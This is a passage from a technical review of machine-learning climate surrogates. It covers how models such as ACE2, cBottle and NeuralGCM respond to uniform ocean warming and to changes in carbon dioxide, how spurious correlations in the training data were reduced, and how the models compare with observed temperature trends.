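DLESyM fills in sea surface temperatures over each continent by interpolating along lines of latitude between the oceans on either side. In the warmed runs, the 2 or 4 kelvin is added to these values too. The network also receives a land–sea mask, which encourages it to ignore the filled values but does not prevent it from using them. If it uses them, it can warm the land by responding to the local input, without having learned how an ocean affects a continent. Only land warming beyond the imposed 2 or 4 kelvin would then need another explanation.

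Filling land points with a constant temperature could have the opposite effect and limit warming over land. cBottle-1.3 receives 290 kelvin at every land point even when the ocean is warmed, so a large part of its input map still describes the present climate. Its training data include seasonal steps of 4 kelvin between the ocean and the fill value at individual coasts, but never an added 4 kelvin at all coasts at once.

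Henn and colleagues point out that the fill method cannot explain all the results. The two ArchesWeather models and cBottle-1.3 all use constant fill values, yet the ArchesWeather models warm the land and cBottle-1.3 cools it. NeuralGCM and ACE2.1-ERA5 avoid fill values, and they also respond in opposite directions.

An anonymous referee objects in *Reviewer Comments on "AIMIP Phase 1"* (2026) that the paper does not establish how much of the spread comes from these differences. The referee asks for the warming each model actually received and for tests of how much the choice matters. Two extra runs would help, one of DLESyM with only the ocean points raised and one of cBottle-1.3 with the fill value raised too. Until someone does them, DLESyM's land warming is weaker evidence of generalisation than NeuralGCM's.

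### Three surrogates against one physics-based model

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, examined fewer models but many more variables. They ran ACE2-ERA5, NeuralGCM and the original cBottle for ten years with an average seasonal cycle of SST, then for ten years with the ocean 2 kelvin warmer. They compared the results with those of AM4, which is also the atmospheric part of GFDL-CM4. ACE2-ERA5 takes carbon dioxide as an input, which they held at about 370 parts per million in both runs.

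| Response to an ocean 2 K warmer | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2-ERA5 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global near-surface air | Over 2 K | Over 2 K | Under 2 K | Under 2 K |
| Land | Warms more than ocean | Warms more than ocean | Warms in places, cools in others | Warms too little |
| Tropical upper troposphere | Warms more than surface | Warms more than surface | Warms about as much as surface | Warms about as much as surface |
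| Upper-level westerly winds | Strengthen | Strengthen | Mixed changes | Mixed changes |
| Global rainfall | About 3% more per K | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Heaviest tropical rain | 4.6% more per K | 3.8% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Net energy loss to space | Increases | No output | Increases less | Decreases |

"Heaviest rain" here means the daily amount that a location exceeds on one day in a thousand. This version of NeuralGCM does not output near-surface air temperature, so its temperature values come from the 1,000 hPa pressure level.

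NeuralGCM came closest to AM4 overall, but it warmed the poles too little and strongly cooled the stratosphere, which AM4 hardly cooled at all. It also became unstable in a first attempt at the warmed run. Zhang and Merlis obtained a stable run by using average SST from 2000 to 2020, closer to NeuralGCM's training period, but on some types of processor the public version still drifted until it failed.

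The Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, weakened by about 1 percent in AM4. None of the surrogates reproduced this change. Their changes were much larger, and in ACE2 and cBottle the pattern was little like AM4's. At some latitudes, the winds in these two models implied a net flow of air through the ground.

The original cBottle warmed the land weakly, while the AIMIP version cooled it. The two versions differ in training period, inputs and output variables, among other things. A result for one version of a surrogate may therefore not hold for the next, even if their designs are nearly the same.

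### Why rainfall generalised better

ACE2 and cBottle warmed too little but still produced about the right increase in rainfall. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the present climate contains the necessary relationships. ERA5 shows in every season and at every latitude that warm air can hold more vapour than cold air. It also shows that tropical rain is usually weak until the column of air holds about 50 mm of water vapour, then increases steeply. A network can learn both relationships from individual columns and apply them over a warmer ocean.

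The learned relationships are only partly right, because the amount of vapour needed for heavy rain also rises in a warmer climate, where the air can hold more before it saturates. Suppose a column with 46 mm of vapour gains 14 percent, as expected for 2 kelvin of warming, and reaches 52 mm. It would begin to rain heavily if the threshold stayed at 50 mm, but not if the threshold also rose by 14 percent, to 57 mm. A surrogate that keeps the present threshold would therefore produce too much extra rain.

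In NeuralGCM, the threshold rose by about 10 mm, much as in AM4. It changed less in the other two surrogates, which on its own would have made their rainfall increase too large. But rain from the wettest columns also intensified less in all the surrogates than in AM4, which lowered the average. Part of the agreement in global rainfall therefore comes from errors that cancel, and they may not cancel when the oceans are 4 kelvin warmer.

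The geographical pattern is stronger evidence, since two opposite errors are less likely to cancel everywhere. ACE2 and NeuralGCM both made the wet equatorial belt wetter and the dry subtropics drier. They also widened the subtropical dry zones. The simple formula for P − E does not predict this widening, which in physics-based models results from changes in the winds.

Present-day air columns are a less direct guide to land temperature and radiation. Land warming depends on a connection between distant columns. The planet's energy balance is a small difference between large flows of sunlight and heat, so moderate cloud errors can change its sign.

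### A feedback with the wrong sign

The net energy that the planet gains, N, is incoming sunlight S minus reflected sunlight R and the heat H that it radiates to space:

N = S − R − H

Incoming sunlight does not change in the test, so the feedback parameter is

λ = −ΔN / ΔT = (ΔR + ΔH) / ΔT

If λ is positive, a planet that becomes slightly too warm loses more energy and cools back down, but if λ is negative, it gains energy and warms further.

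The numbers below are illustrative, but their signs and ranking follow Zhang and Merlis. All are for an ocean 2 kelvin warmer:

| | Like AM4 | Like ACE2 | Like cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heat to space, W/m² | +4.4 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
| Change in reflected sunlight, W/m² | −0.8 | −0.8 | −4.0 |
| Extra energy lost, W/m² | 3.6 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| λ per kelvin of SST, W/m² per K | 1.8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

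cBottle does radiate more heat when the ocean warms, but it reflects so much less sunlight that the planet gains energy overall. With prescribed SST, this has no visible consequence, since the ocean cannot respond. If the surface could warm, its temperature departure T would follow

C dT/dt = −λT, so T(t) = T₀ exp(−λt / C)

where C is its heat capacity. For roughly the top 50 metres of the ocean, C is about 5 W/m² per kelvin, multiplied by one year. With λ = 1.8, a departure of 0.1 kelvin shrinks to 0.02 kelvin in five years. With λ = −1.0, it grows to 5.5 kelvin in twenty years, without any greenhouse forcing. No adjustment to the forcing could make such a model usable for a long projection with an interactive ocean.

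ACE2's feedback has the correct sign, but whether its size is acceptable depends on whether it is calculated from air or sea surface temperature. Its energy loss increases less than AM4's, but its air also warms less. If the air warms by 1.3 kelvin in the ACE2 example and by 2.2 kelvin in the AM4 example, energy loss increases by 1.5 and 1.6 W/m² per kelvin of air warming, respectively. This apparent agreement would hide a large error in projected ocean warming, because in a coupled run the ocean keeps warming until the energy loss balances the forcing. A steady forcing of 3.6 W/m² would warm the sea surface by 2.0 kelvin with the AM4 values and by 3.6 kelvin with the ACE2 values.

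cBottle's feedback has the correct sign in another experiment. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only a patch of ocean at a time, the planet lost more energy. They suggest that the patches resemble regional warming in the training data, such as El Niño, while an ocean that warms everywhere does not. In a linear model, the response to uniform warming would equal the sum of the responses to patches that together cover the ocean. A surrogate can depart from this rule, so passing a series of regional tests does not guarantee a correct global response.

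### Learned persistence

The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, suggests that the failures have a common cause. Tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a network trained on short forecasts learns to rely heavily on the present state of the atmosphere. If the ocean suddenly becomes warmer, the network keeps the atmosphere near its old state, whereas a physics-based model would warm it.

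A simple model shows when this would happen. Let T be the departure of air temperature from normal, s the departure of SST, and

Tₙ₊₁ = a Tₙ + c s

The weight a expresses persistence and c the influence of the ocean. As in the earlier example of a rollout under constant forcing, the temperature settles at

T = c s / (1 − a)

With a = 0.975 and c = 0.025, the air takes up nearly all the ocean's warming within two months. With a = 0.999 and c = 0.001, it takes a few years. The AIMIP runs last 46 years, so even strong persistence would only delay the warming. The air would fail to warm only if a = 1 and c = 0.

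Persistence can still reduce accuracy indirectly by magnifying the effect of small errors in the weights. If c is too small by 0.0005, the final warming is 2 percent too small with a = 0.975, but 50 percent too small with a = 0.999.

This may apply to models that step forward in time, such as ACE2. It cannot apply to cBottle, which has no memory of earlier states, as Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*. cBottle uses the SST and the date to generate each atmosphere independently. It still has some of the worst responses to uniform warming, so persistence is not the common cause of all the failures.

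Singh and colleagues propose a different explanation for the ArchesWeather models. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to give an average answer when its inputs are unfamiliar, which pulls its predictions towards the training climate. They also suspect that their models rely too little on the SST input. A second referee of the paper by Henn and colleagues suspected something similar of the AIMIP models with almost no historical warming trend.

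An experiment on weather models supports the idea that models drift towards their training climate. In *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026) started four models from a simulated atmosphere of 2049 and ran them for up to ten days. GraphCast drifted towards its cooler training climate, most strongly in the northern summer, whereas a model that simply preserved its starting conditions would have stayed warm. The drift was smaller in NeuralGCM and in AIFS, the weather model of the European centre ECMWF. The fourth model, GenCast, became too warm over the southern oceans.

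GraphCast's result also casts doubt on one proposed remedy. Singh and colleagues suggest training a network to predict the change from one step to the next, so that any pull towards the average would act on the change rather than the state. GraphCast, which they name as an example of this approach, still drifted.

### Large-scale inputs and missing dynamics

Henn and colleagues suspect that some architectures badly handle changes that span the whole map. cBottle's contrasting responses to patches and to uniform warming fit this idea. A common processing step called instance normalization could contribute, because it subtracts each internal signal's average over the map, which can weaken a uniform change. ACE2-ERA5 uses this step and ACE2.1-ERA5 does not, but both predict cooling over parts of the land, so the step cannot be the only cause. A misleading carbon dioxide signal cannot be the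 only cause either, because ACE2.1-ERA5 has no carbon dioxide input.

Another possibility is that learned models lack the dynamics that connect ocean and land. Zhang and Merlis point out that NeuralGCM's dynamical core can spread warming through the upper air much as a physics-based model does. Ocean and land are strongly connected in physics-based models. Baxter and colleagues examined runs with observed SST and found that land warmed by 0.60 kelvin between 1981 and 2014 even when greenhouse gases and other outside influences stayed at pre-industrial levels. It warmed by 0.90 kelvin when those influences also changed, so about two-thirds of the land warming occurred without any direct effect of greenhouse gases over land.

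NeuralGCM's stronger upper-level winds are also consistent with its warming aloft, as the equations in its core require. This is good evidence that dynamics play a role, but NeuralGCM was also trained differently from the other surrogates, which Zhang and Merlis give as an alternative explanation. The first AIMIP referee raises the same objection to the whole comparison, because the models differ in architecture, training, time step and output variables. Developers would have to change one of these at a time to isolate the cause.

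### Whether the test is fair

The developers of these models did not design them for this test. Henn (2026), in *Introducing AIMIP*, calls a sudden warming of the whole ocean physically unlikely and says that generalisation may matter less for other uses. One such use is sampling the climate risks of the training period, where a surrogate can supply many more simulated years than a physics-based model. A poor result in this test does not rule out that use.

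No observations show the true response to this warming, and Singh and colleagues stress that physics-based models have biases of their own. The imposed conditions are also unrealistic, because sea ice stays where it was beside water that is 4 kelvin warmer. It would therefore be wrong to treat AM4's exact rainfall map or cloud response as the truth, or to count small departures from either as failures.

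Despite these objections, it is still an error for a model to show continents cooling when the ocean warms, or the planet gaining energy as it gets hotter. Both results contradict well-understood physics, whichever physics-based model is the reference. Predicting the response to unfamiliar conditions is also the whole purpose of a model used for projections. Gavin Schmidt, who considers emulation a success for several other purposes, concludes that "none of these emulators are real climate models yet".

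The three AIMIP models that wrongly cooled the land in this artificial test also fell furthest below the observed land temperatures of 2015–2024, by 0.85 to 1.1 kelvin according to Baxter and colleagues.

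## Separating the effects of ocean temperature and carbon dioxide

The AIMIP models differ in too many ways for comparing them to show why some predict that land cools when the ocean warms. The Allen Institute for AI's (Ai2) ACE models allow a better-controlled comparison because they share much of their design and can be trained on the same parent model, SHiELD. Two of them, ACE2-SHiELD and ACE2-SOM, failed badly when ocean temperature and carbon dioxide did not rise together. Ai2 largely fixed this in 2026 by changing the training data.

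### An ocean that can respond

A run with prescribed SST cannot show how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, because the modeller has already chosen the temperature of most of its surface. The simplest way to let the ocean respond is a slab ocean, which treats the upper ocean as one well-mixed layer of water:

ρ c h · dT/dt = F + Q

Here ρ is the density of water, c its heat capacity, h the depth of the layer and T its temperature. F is the net energy the water receives from the atmosphere, and Q is the heat ocean currents bring in or carry away. In a layer 40 metres deep, an extra 8 W/m² at first warms the water by about 1.6 kelvin per year. The warming then slows because warmer water gives off more heat.

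A slab ocean has no currents, so Q must be supplied from outside the model. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, ran SHiELD for 30 years with the average SST of recent decades, recorded F, and solved the equation for the Q that would hold the ocean at those temperatures. They then used the same Q, layer depth and sea ice in every climate. Fixing the sea ice removes an important feedback, in which melting ice exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight. They cite an earlier study in which switching off this feedback over sea and land reduced high-latitude warming by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

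With a slab ocean, modellers can run two standard experiments using little computing time. In an equilibrium run, they hold carbon dioxide constant and study the climate once it has stabilised. In an abrupt quadrupling, they instantly multiply carbon dioxide by four and follow the adjustment. The air and land respond within weeks to years, but the ocean starts far below its new equilibrium temperature and warms slowly. This second experiment takes only about ten simulated years with a slab ocean, compared with at least 150 with a deep ocean.

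### Where ACE2-SOM succeeded and failed

ACE2-SOM joins the ACE2 network to a slab ocean. The network predicts the energy fluxes that make up F, and the slab equation uses them to update the ocean temperature every six hours. Clark and colleagues trained the network on 120 years of SHiELD's equilibrium climates, with 40 years each at one, two and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide concentration of 363 parts per million.

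They withheld the climate at three times that concentration, and ACE2-SOM reproduced it without drift. Its error in the map of average surface temperature was 74 percent smaller than that of a coarse version of SHiELD with grid boxes about 400 km wide, and its rainfall error was 70 percent smaller. The coarse model compares better on changes than on absolute values, because many of its biases cancel when one climate is subtracted from another. Both models reproduced the pattern of warming to within 0.6 kelvin, and ACE2-SOM's error was about a quarter smaller than the coarse model's.

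The next test raised carbon dioxide by 2 percent a year for 70 years, which quadruples it. ACE2-SOM's surface temperature and rainfall followed SHiELD's closely. Its stratosphere should have cooled steadily but changed abruptly when carbon dioxide reached about 1.4 and 2.2 times its starting level. Clark and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate certain stratospheric conditions with certain carbon dioxide concentrations. Ai2 concluded from the surface results that ACE2-SOM is "useful for simulating a warming climate". But the ocean stays close to equilibrium in such a slow run, so a network that inferred most of the climate from carbon dioxide alone could also do well on this test.

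The abrupt quadrupling exposed this shortcut. ACE2-SOM's atmosphere moved almost at once to the state it should have reached only after years of ocean warming. This jump violated conservation of energy. Warming a whole column of air by 5 kelvin takes about 50 million joules per square metre, or 19 W/m² for a month. Quadrupled carbon dioxide initially traps only about 8 W/m², and most of that goes into the ocean. Clark and colleagues found that the energy gained by ACE2-SOM's atmosphere did not match the fluxes the network predicted at the top and bottom of the atmosphere.

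The slab ocean warmed at a realistic rate, but only because large errors cancelled. The network overestimated the heat radiated down from the air to the water, and partly offset this by also overestimating the heat radiated up from the water. The upward excess was 5 to 10 W/m². The ocean would have to be 0.9 to 1.7 kelvin too warm to radiate that much extra heat, and ACE2-SOM's ocean temperature was never that far off.

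To isolate the fault, Clark and colleagues held the atmosphere and surface fixed and changed only the carbon dioxide value. In SHiELD, this noticeably alters only the heat radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere and the heat radiation reaching the surface. In ACE2-SOM, it also altered the sunlight at the surface and the heat that the surface emits, neither of which should depend directly on carbon dioxide. The network had learned these links because all the quantities changed together in its training data.

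Clark and colleagues retrained the network on the run with gradually rising carbon dioxide, which contains many concentrations instead of three, but the faults in the abrupt test and the diagnostic test remained. This is expected mathematically, because when ocean temperature and carbon dioxide rise together, extra points along the same line cannot separate their effects.

### Training runs with independent carbon dioxide

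ACE2-SHiELD, the other failed member, was trained on Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) runs, which follow the observed SST, sea ice and carbon dioxide of past decades. It cooled the land in the uniform warming test, which Zhang and Merlis call a fundamental benchmark in climate research. The ocean in that test is too warm for its carbon dioxide, whereas in ACE2-SOM's failure the ocean was too cold because carbon dioxide had quadrupled.

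Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, therefore ran SHiELD in a way that no real climate would behave. They made nine five-year runs that all start from the average seasonal cycle of SST and warm the whole ocean by 1 kelvin per year. Every 30 days, carbon dioxide jumps to a new random value:

X = X₀ · 2ⁿ

The exponent n is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2. The central value X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 concentration, with three runs at each value. For example, when n goes from 1.3 to −0.7 in a month in a run centred on twice the 1997 concentration, carbon dioxide falls from 4.9 to 1.2 times its 1997 concentration. The ocean warms by only 0.08 kelvin in that month. A network that infers the temperature of the lower atmosphere from carbon dioxide will therefore be wrong repeatedly.

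Powers of two are a suitable choice because each doubling of carbon dioxide traps roughly the same extra amount of heat. The 30-day interval is long enough for the stratosphere, which adjusts over a week or so, to approach its new temperature. The two influences also appear to be physically separable. Menzel, Orbe and Polvani (2026) found that, in a NASA climate model, the response of the stratospheric circulation to quadrupled carbon dioxide is the sum of the responses to warmer SST, direct radiative cooling and changes in ozone.

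The main training set contains 90 simulated years, with 30 each from AMIP runs, equilibrium climates and the new runs. That is at least a quarter less than the 120 years used for ACE2-SOM or the roughly 132 used for ACE2-SHiELD. Clark and colleagues also trained networks without the new runs, on 45 years of AMIP data and 45 years of equilibrium data. This comparison helps isolate the effect of the new runs, because the new surrogate, ACE2S-SHiELD+, also differs from its predecessors in design. Its network is larger and stochastic, so it can produce different outcomes from the same starting state, and its training loss is lower when those outcomes have a realistic spread.

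### The energy constraint

Clark and colleagues trained each version with and without an energy constraint. At every step, the constraint compares the energy gained by the simulated atmosphere with the energy supplied by the predicted fluxes. It removes any difference by adding one temperature correction everywhere:

δT = [Δt · (G + H₀) − ΔE] / C

ΔE is the atmosphere's energy gain per square metre over the step, G is the predicted net energy flux into the atmosphere, and C is its heat capacity. The constant H₀ is 1.13 W/m² because SHiELD itself gains energy at about that rate from no identified source. A mismatch of 10 W/m² over a six-hour step produces a correction of about 0.02 kelvin.

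Clark and colleagues used two training sets, each with and without the constraint, for a total of four configurations. They trained two networks per configuration from different random starting parameters, and drew conclusions only where both gave the same result. The table compares these networks with the older surrogates.

| Model | AMIP run with SST 4 K warmer | Abrupt quadrupling of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
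| Older surrogates | ACE2-SHiELD: land cools, air over the ocean warms too little | ACE2-SOM: atmosphere jumps almost at once to its final climate |
| Without new runs, no constraint | Better than ACE2-SHiELD, clear errors remain | Slower than ACE2-SOM, still much too fast |
| Without new runs, with constraint | No consistent difference from the row above | Slower again, still too fast; wrong climate after ten years |
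| With new runs, no constraint | No consistent difference from the row below | Close to SHiELD; energy approximately conserved |
| With new runs and constraint (ACE2S-SHiELD+) | Typical error in the warming map 0.22 K | Close to SHiELD, including over ten years |

An error of 0.22 kelvin is about 5 percent of the imposed ocean warming. ACE2S-SHiELD+ also came close to SHiELD's changes in upper-air temperature, winds, radiation and the heaviest daily rain.

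For the quadrupling of carbon dioxide, Clark and colleagues averaged 36 runs of 90 days, started a month apart, to remove most of the weather noise. SHiELD's stratosphere cooled by about 7.5 kelvin over about 60 days, while its lower atmosphere warmed only gradually. ACE2-SOM's stratosphere finished changing in less than 15 days, and its lower atmosphere reached its final state in about 90 days. ACE2S-SHiELD+ followed SHiELD at every level.

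ACE2-SOM's global rainfall initially dropped by almost 1 mm per day, about ten times as much as in physics-based models. Its atmosphere was gaining water vapour faster than evaporation supplied it, so the step that conserves water reduced rainfall to balance the budget, turning an error in water vapour into an error in rainfall. The new training data fixed this by making water vapour increase at the correct rate.

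The new surrogate also reproduced an effect of clouds, although it has no cloud variables. In SHiELD, cloud cover over the oceans shrinks within days of the quadrupling, so the planet reflects less sunlight. The reduction is largest off the west coasts of Africa, the Americas and Australia, where low cloud is common. ACE2S-SHiELD+ matched the global amount and the pattern of this reduction. This is useful evidence because errors in reflected sunlight gave cBottle a feedback of the wrong sign in the uniform warming test.

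The energy constraint helped mainly when the training data were inadequate. It cannot correct the predicted fluxes themselves, and it spreads its correction evenly over the globe even if the error is local. With the new data, the network nearly conserved energy without the constraint. Clark and colleagues keep it because it makes the model easier to interpret and does not reduce accuracy.

These results also complicate Gavin Schmidt's explanation that surrogates fail because they rely on persistence. ACE2-SOM had the opposite fault, changing too fast after a sudden forcing. Both faults can arise when the training data rarely or never require a network to predict how quickly the atmosphere adjusts.

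### A wider training range

The repaired surrogate passed tests on runs that Clark and colleagues had withheld, but most of the conditions in those runs lay within its new training range. In the last year of the new training runs, the ocean is 4 to 5 kelvin warmer than normal and some of the random carbon dioxide concentrations are close to today's, which covers the main combination in the AMIP warming test. In the first year, the ocean temperature is nearly normal and concentrations are up to 16 times the 1997 level, which covers the start of an abrupt quadrupling.

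Some conditions were still missing from the training runs, which never combined the observed year-to-year changes in SST with 4 kelvin of warming and never held carbon dioxide at four times its normal level over a cold ocean for more than about a month. Clark and colleagues trained the network only with prescribed SST, in rollouts of at most five days, and then connected it to the slab ocean without further training. The network's correct ten-year adjustment is therefore good evidence that it had learned the energy fluxes, but weaker evidence of how it would perform over an ocean 8 kelvin warmer, which would be a true extrapolation.

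In that respect, the result agrees with the 2018 experiments, in which learned schemes worked in a warmer climate after training on data from one. But the networks trained without the new runs still made clear errors when the ocean warmed without an increase in carbon dioxide, even though their training data included the warm equilibrium climate at four times normal carbon dioxide. Those data contained similar values of each input separately, but not in that combination.

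The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of breaking the correlation between ocean temperature and carbon dioxide, because the new runs also added more extreme concentrations and sudden jumps. Clark and colleagues attribute part of the other networks' stratospheric error to the narrower range of concentrations in their training data. These differences matter less in the AMIP warming test, where carbon dioxide rises slowly and stays close to the range that all the networks were trained on, so the most likely cause of the errors there is the missing combinations of ocean temperature and carbon dioxide.

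Training data also affect the conditions under which a surrogate works. Ai2's *HiRO ACE* page describes another surrogate with the same stochastic design, but trained on only nine years of data from a high-resolution version of SHiELD. Ai2 does not expect it to work with past or future SST and carbon dioxide levels outside its training conditions.

### What the repair costs

With this version of SHiELD as the parent model, the nine new runs, totalling 45 simulated years, would require a modest amount of extra computation. At 8,250 watt-hours per simulated year, they would use about 370 kilowatt-hours, not much more than the 280 that Clark and colleagues needed to train ACE2-SOM. With a kilometre-scale parent, the same 45 years would take 54 million core-hours, based on CMIP's figure of 1.2 million core-hours per simulated year.

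Developers also have to run the parent model in ways that serve no other purpose. Gavin Schmidt thinks this problem can be solved. He reports that early results shown at an Ai2 workshop support going further and varying forcings such as ocean temperature almost at random. Clark and colleagues varied only carbon dioxide at random, and the ocean warming they added was uniform and steady.

Other forcings will be harder to add. Methane and nitrous oxide mix through the whole atmosphere, so one number for each might be enough, as it is for carbon dioxide. But aerosols stay near their sources, so a training set would have to vary their location as well as their amount. Clark and colleagues regard how to design such data as an open question.

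Nobody can run the real atmosphere with randomly chosen carbon dioxide levels, so this method works only for surrogates trained on a physics-based model. The surrogate then inherits that model's errors, including any error in how its clouds respond to warming. Surrogates trained on ERA5 avoid that dependence, but their training data lack the necessary combinations of ocean temperature and carbon dioxide, and their success is easy to overrate. For example, *LUCIE-3D* (2025) presents an ERA5-trained surrogate that gives different results for rising and constant carbon dioxide, and argues that this confirms a physically consistent response. But a surrogate that wrongly attributes the ocean's influence to carbon dioxide would also show a difference, possibly a larger one. The same paper reports that the surrogate's lowest layer of air over the ocean does not respond correctly to rising SST.

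Even after the repair, one of four 1,000-year runs of ACE2S-SHiELD+ went wrong. In year 506, stratospheric humidity fell almost to zero, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 kelvin over about eight years, although the forcing had not changed. Comparisons between configurations suggest that neither the new data nor the energy constraint was the main cause. Ai2's model card, *ACE2S-SHiELD+*, warns of such jumps and of poor generalisation to unfamiliar sea ice. It describes the model as a research tool, 68 times as fast as SHiELD, and advises against using it for operational climate predictions.

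### Whether any surrogate has a climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in global surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles. In November 2026, a few months after the work on ACE2S-SHiELD+, Gavin Schmidt wrote that emulators "don't have a climate sensitivity to CO2" and respond to hardly any forcing except sea surface temperature. To have one, a surrogate must receive carbon dioxide as an input, be coupled to an ocean that can warm, and predict the right energy fluxes between the atmosphere and the ocean.

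Most surrogates fail at least one of these conditions. The AIMIP models do not take carbon dioxide as an input and use prescribed SST. SamudrACE has its own ocean but was trained under constant forcing. The version of ACE2 trained on ERA5 does take carbon dioxide as an input. *ACE2-NEMO* (Antonio, Strommen and colleagues, 2026) coupled it, without retraining, to NEMO, a physics-based model of the full-depth ocean. In a run from 1950 to 2020, global air temperature was realistic until about 1980. The sea surface then cooled, apparently because ACE2 exaggerated a decrease in the sunlight reaching the surface. NEMO's ocean differs from ERA5's, so carbon dioxide may not be the only reason for the error, but the coupled model clearly lacks a usable sensitivity.

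ACE2-SOM and ACE2S-SHiELD+ are exceptions. When carbon dioxide rises, both warm by about as much as SHiELD does with a slab ocean, fixed currents and fixed sea ice. ACE2S-SHiELD+ also matches SHiELD's speed of warming and energy fluxes. Schmidt's statement is therefore too broad if it covers every surrogate. However, these surrogates quickly reproduce one simplified model's sensitivity to one gas, and they don't provide an independent estimate of the Earth's sensitivity.

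Schmidt adds that emulators cannot be tested on past climates such as the last ice age. This still applies to ACE2S-SHiELD+, because its training data include carbon dioxide levels as low as those of the ice age but no ocean much colder than today's. Researchers have started testing ocean surrogates on past climates. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) takes surrogates trained on a simulated pre-industrial ocean and drives them with conditions from about 6,000 years ago, and also does the reverse. The two periods differ mainly in the seasonal distribution of sunlight, so the experiment tests the response to forcing in general more than the sensitivity to carbon dioxide.

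A projection would require replacing the slab ocean with a full ocean that has currents and changing ice. Clark and colleagues do not know whether a coupled surrogate such as SamudrACE would need only an atmosphere that supplies the right fluxes, or would also need specially designed training data for the ocean and ice.

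## Tests against the observed record: past trends and record-breaking weather

A surrogate can match its parent model perfectly and still be wrong about the Earth, so comparing it with observations is a more direct test. In ERA5, air over land warmed by 0.96 kelvin between 1981 and 2014, so a surrogate given the ocean temperatures of those years should produce about the same warming over land. The weather also breaks local records every year, which gives forecasters many thousands of test cases outside the range of earlier data.

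This record can test only part of what a projection needs. It contains about 1 kelvin of land warming, and most surrogates learned from the same decades that they are then asked to reproduce. AIMIP's training period, 1979 to 2014, covers the whole of the 1981–2014 trend, which leaves only 2015 to 2024 out-of-sample. Ten years are too few to measure a trend. Suppose that annual land temperature varies randomly by σ = 0.15 kelvin around a steady rise. The standard error of a fitted trend is then

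σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the year and t̄ the middle of the period. That is 0.17 kelvin per decade for ten years of data, more than half of the observed warming rate of 0.28. With 34 years it is 0.03. The withheld decade is therefore more useful for checking a surrogate's average temperature than its trend.

### Warming over land since 1981

Baxter and colleagues compared the AIMIP models with ERA5 and with physics-based models that also received the observed SST. The ranges in the table cover the middle 90 percent of runs.

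| | Land warming, 1981–2014 |
|---|---|
| ERA5 | 0.96 K |
| Physics-based models | 0.63 to 1.06 K |
| AIMIP models | −0.28 to 1.18 K |

The AIMIP range is more than three times as wide as the physics-based models' range, even though all the AIMIP models learned from ERA5. MD-1.5, which cooled the land slightly, accounts for the negative values. Without it, the range is 0.26 to 1.24 kelvin, still more than twice as wide as the physics-based range.

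The two NeuralGCM models followed ERA5 closely, consistent with their good results in the uniform warming test. But other versions may not do as well. In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, Gan Zhang (2026) ran a version of NeuralGCM with learned rainfall and a different SST dataset, and the model warmed only a third as fast as ERA5.

ACE2.1-ERA5 simulated almost no warming over land. DLESyM simulated too little, although it receives ocean temperatures interpolated over land. The ArchesWeather models had realistic trends, but partly because their land temperature jumped abruptly at a random date between 1981 and 1994, and a straight line fitted through a jump looks like gradual warming. The jump started in the stratosphere. When Baxter and colleagues fitted it separately, the ratio of land to ocean warming fell by 34 percent in ArchesWeather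 and 19 percent in ArchesWeatherGen.

cBottle-1.3 kept its average land temperature within 0.04 kelvin of ERA5 during the training years, then fell 0.85 kelvin below it in 2015–2024. Henn and colleagues report that most AIMIP models were too cold in that decade. Yet cBottle's year-to-year variations, with the trend removed, matched ERA5 even better than before, with a correlation of 0.87 instead of 0.78. It still responded correctly to a warm or cool year in the ocean while losing the long-term warming. A developer who looked only at the correlation would have missed the problem.

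### Right trends with the wrong causes

A surrogate trained on ERA5 can also reproduce a trend without having learned what causes it. Baxter and colleagues found several examples.

The clearest example is the stratosphere, which has cooled as the surface has warmed. Extra carbon dioxide helps its thin air radiate heat to space, and the loss of ozone reduces the sunlight it absorbs. The AIMIP models receive neither gas as an input, yet most of them simulate stratospheric cooling. This is probably because carbon dioxide, ozone loss and ocean temperature changed together in the training data, so the networks learned to cool the stratosphere when the ocean warms. That would also explain why NeuralGCM cooled the stratosphere so strongly in the uniform warming test. The link between ocean warming and stratospheric cooling will become less reliable as the ozone layer recovers while the ocean continues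 to warm.

A second example is the quasi-biennial oscillation, a cycle of reversing winds high above the equator that takes a little over two years. Waves rising from the lower atmosphere drive it, and ocean temperatures do not set its timing. A surrogate that receives only sea surface temperatures should therefore produce a cycle that drifts out of step with the real one. Yet every run of cBottle-1.3 matched the observed winds from 1980 to 2014 with a correlation of 0.98. From 2015 to 2024, the correlation was −0.1.

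cBottle has no memory of earlier states, so it cannot carry an oscillation forward in time. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it recognised each month's SST pattern and retrieved the stratospheric winds that went with it in the training data. Even without carbon dioxide as an input, then, a network can identify the date from the ocean's pattern.

Baxter and colleagues tested which input drives the trends in ACE2-ERA5 by running it 37 times with observed SST and rising carbon dioxide, and 37 times with the same SST but carbon dioxide fixed at its average over the training years. ACE2-ERA5 reproduced the observed warming well when carbon dioxide rose, but when it was fixed, land warming disappeared and temperature trends in the tropical atmosphere fell to nearly zero. Physics-based models still produce about two-thirds of their land warming in the equivalent experiment.

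ACE2-ERA5 therefore behaves much like the rule in the earlier example that predicts land warming from carbon dioxide alone. If emission cuts held the carbon dioxide concentration steady, the ocean would keep warming for decades, but ACE2-ERA5 would wrongly simulate no further warming over land.

The confusion doesn't extend to every variable. ERA5 has a trend in Europe's summer winds, with alternating northward and southward winds strengthening from the North Atlantic into Eurasia. When carbon dioxide was fixed, ACE2-ERA5 retained 31 percent of the trend on one measure and 68 percent on another, compared with 31 and 69 percent for physics-based models.

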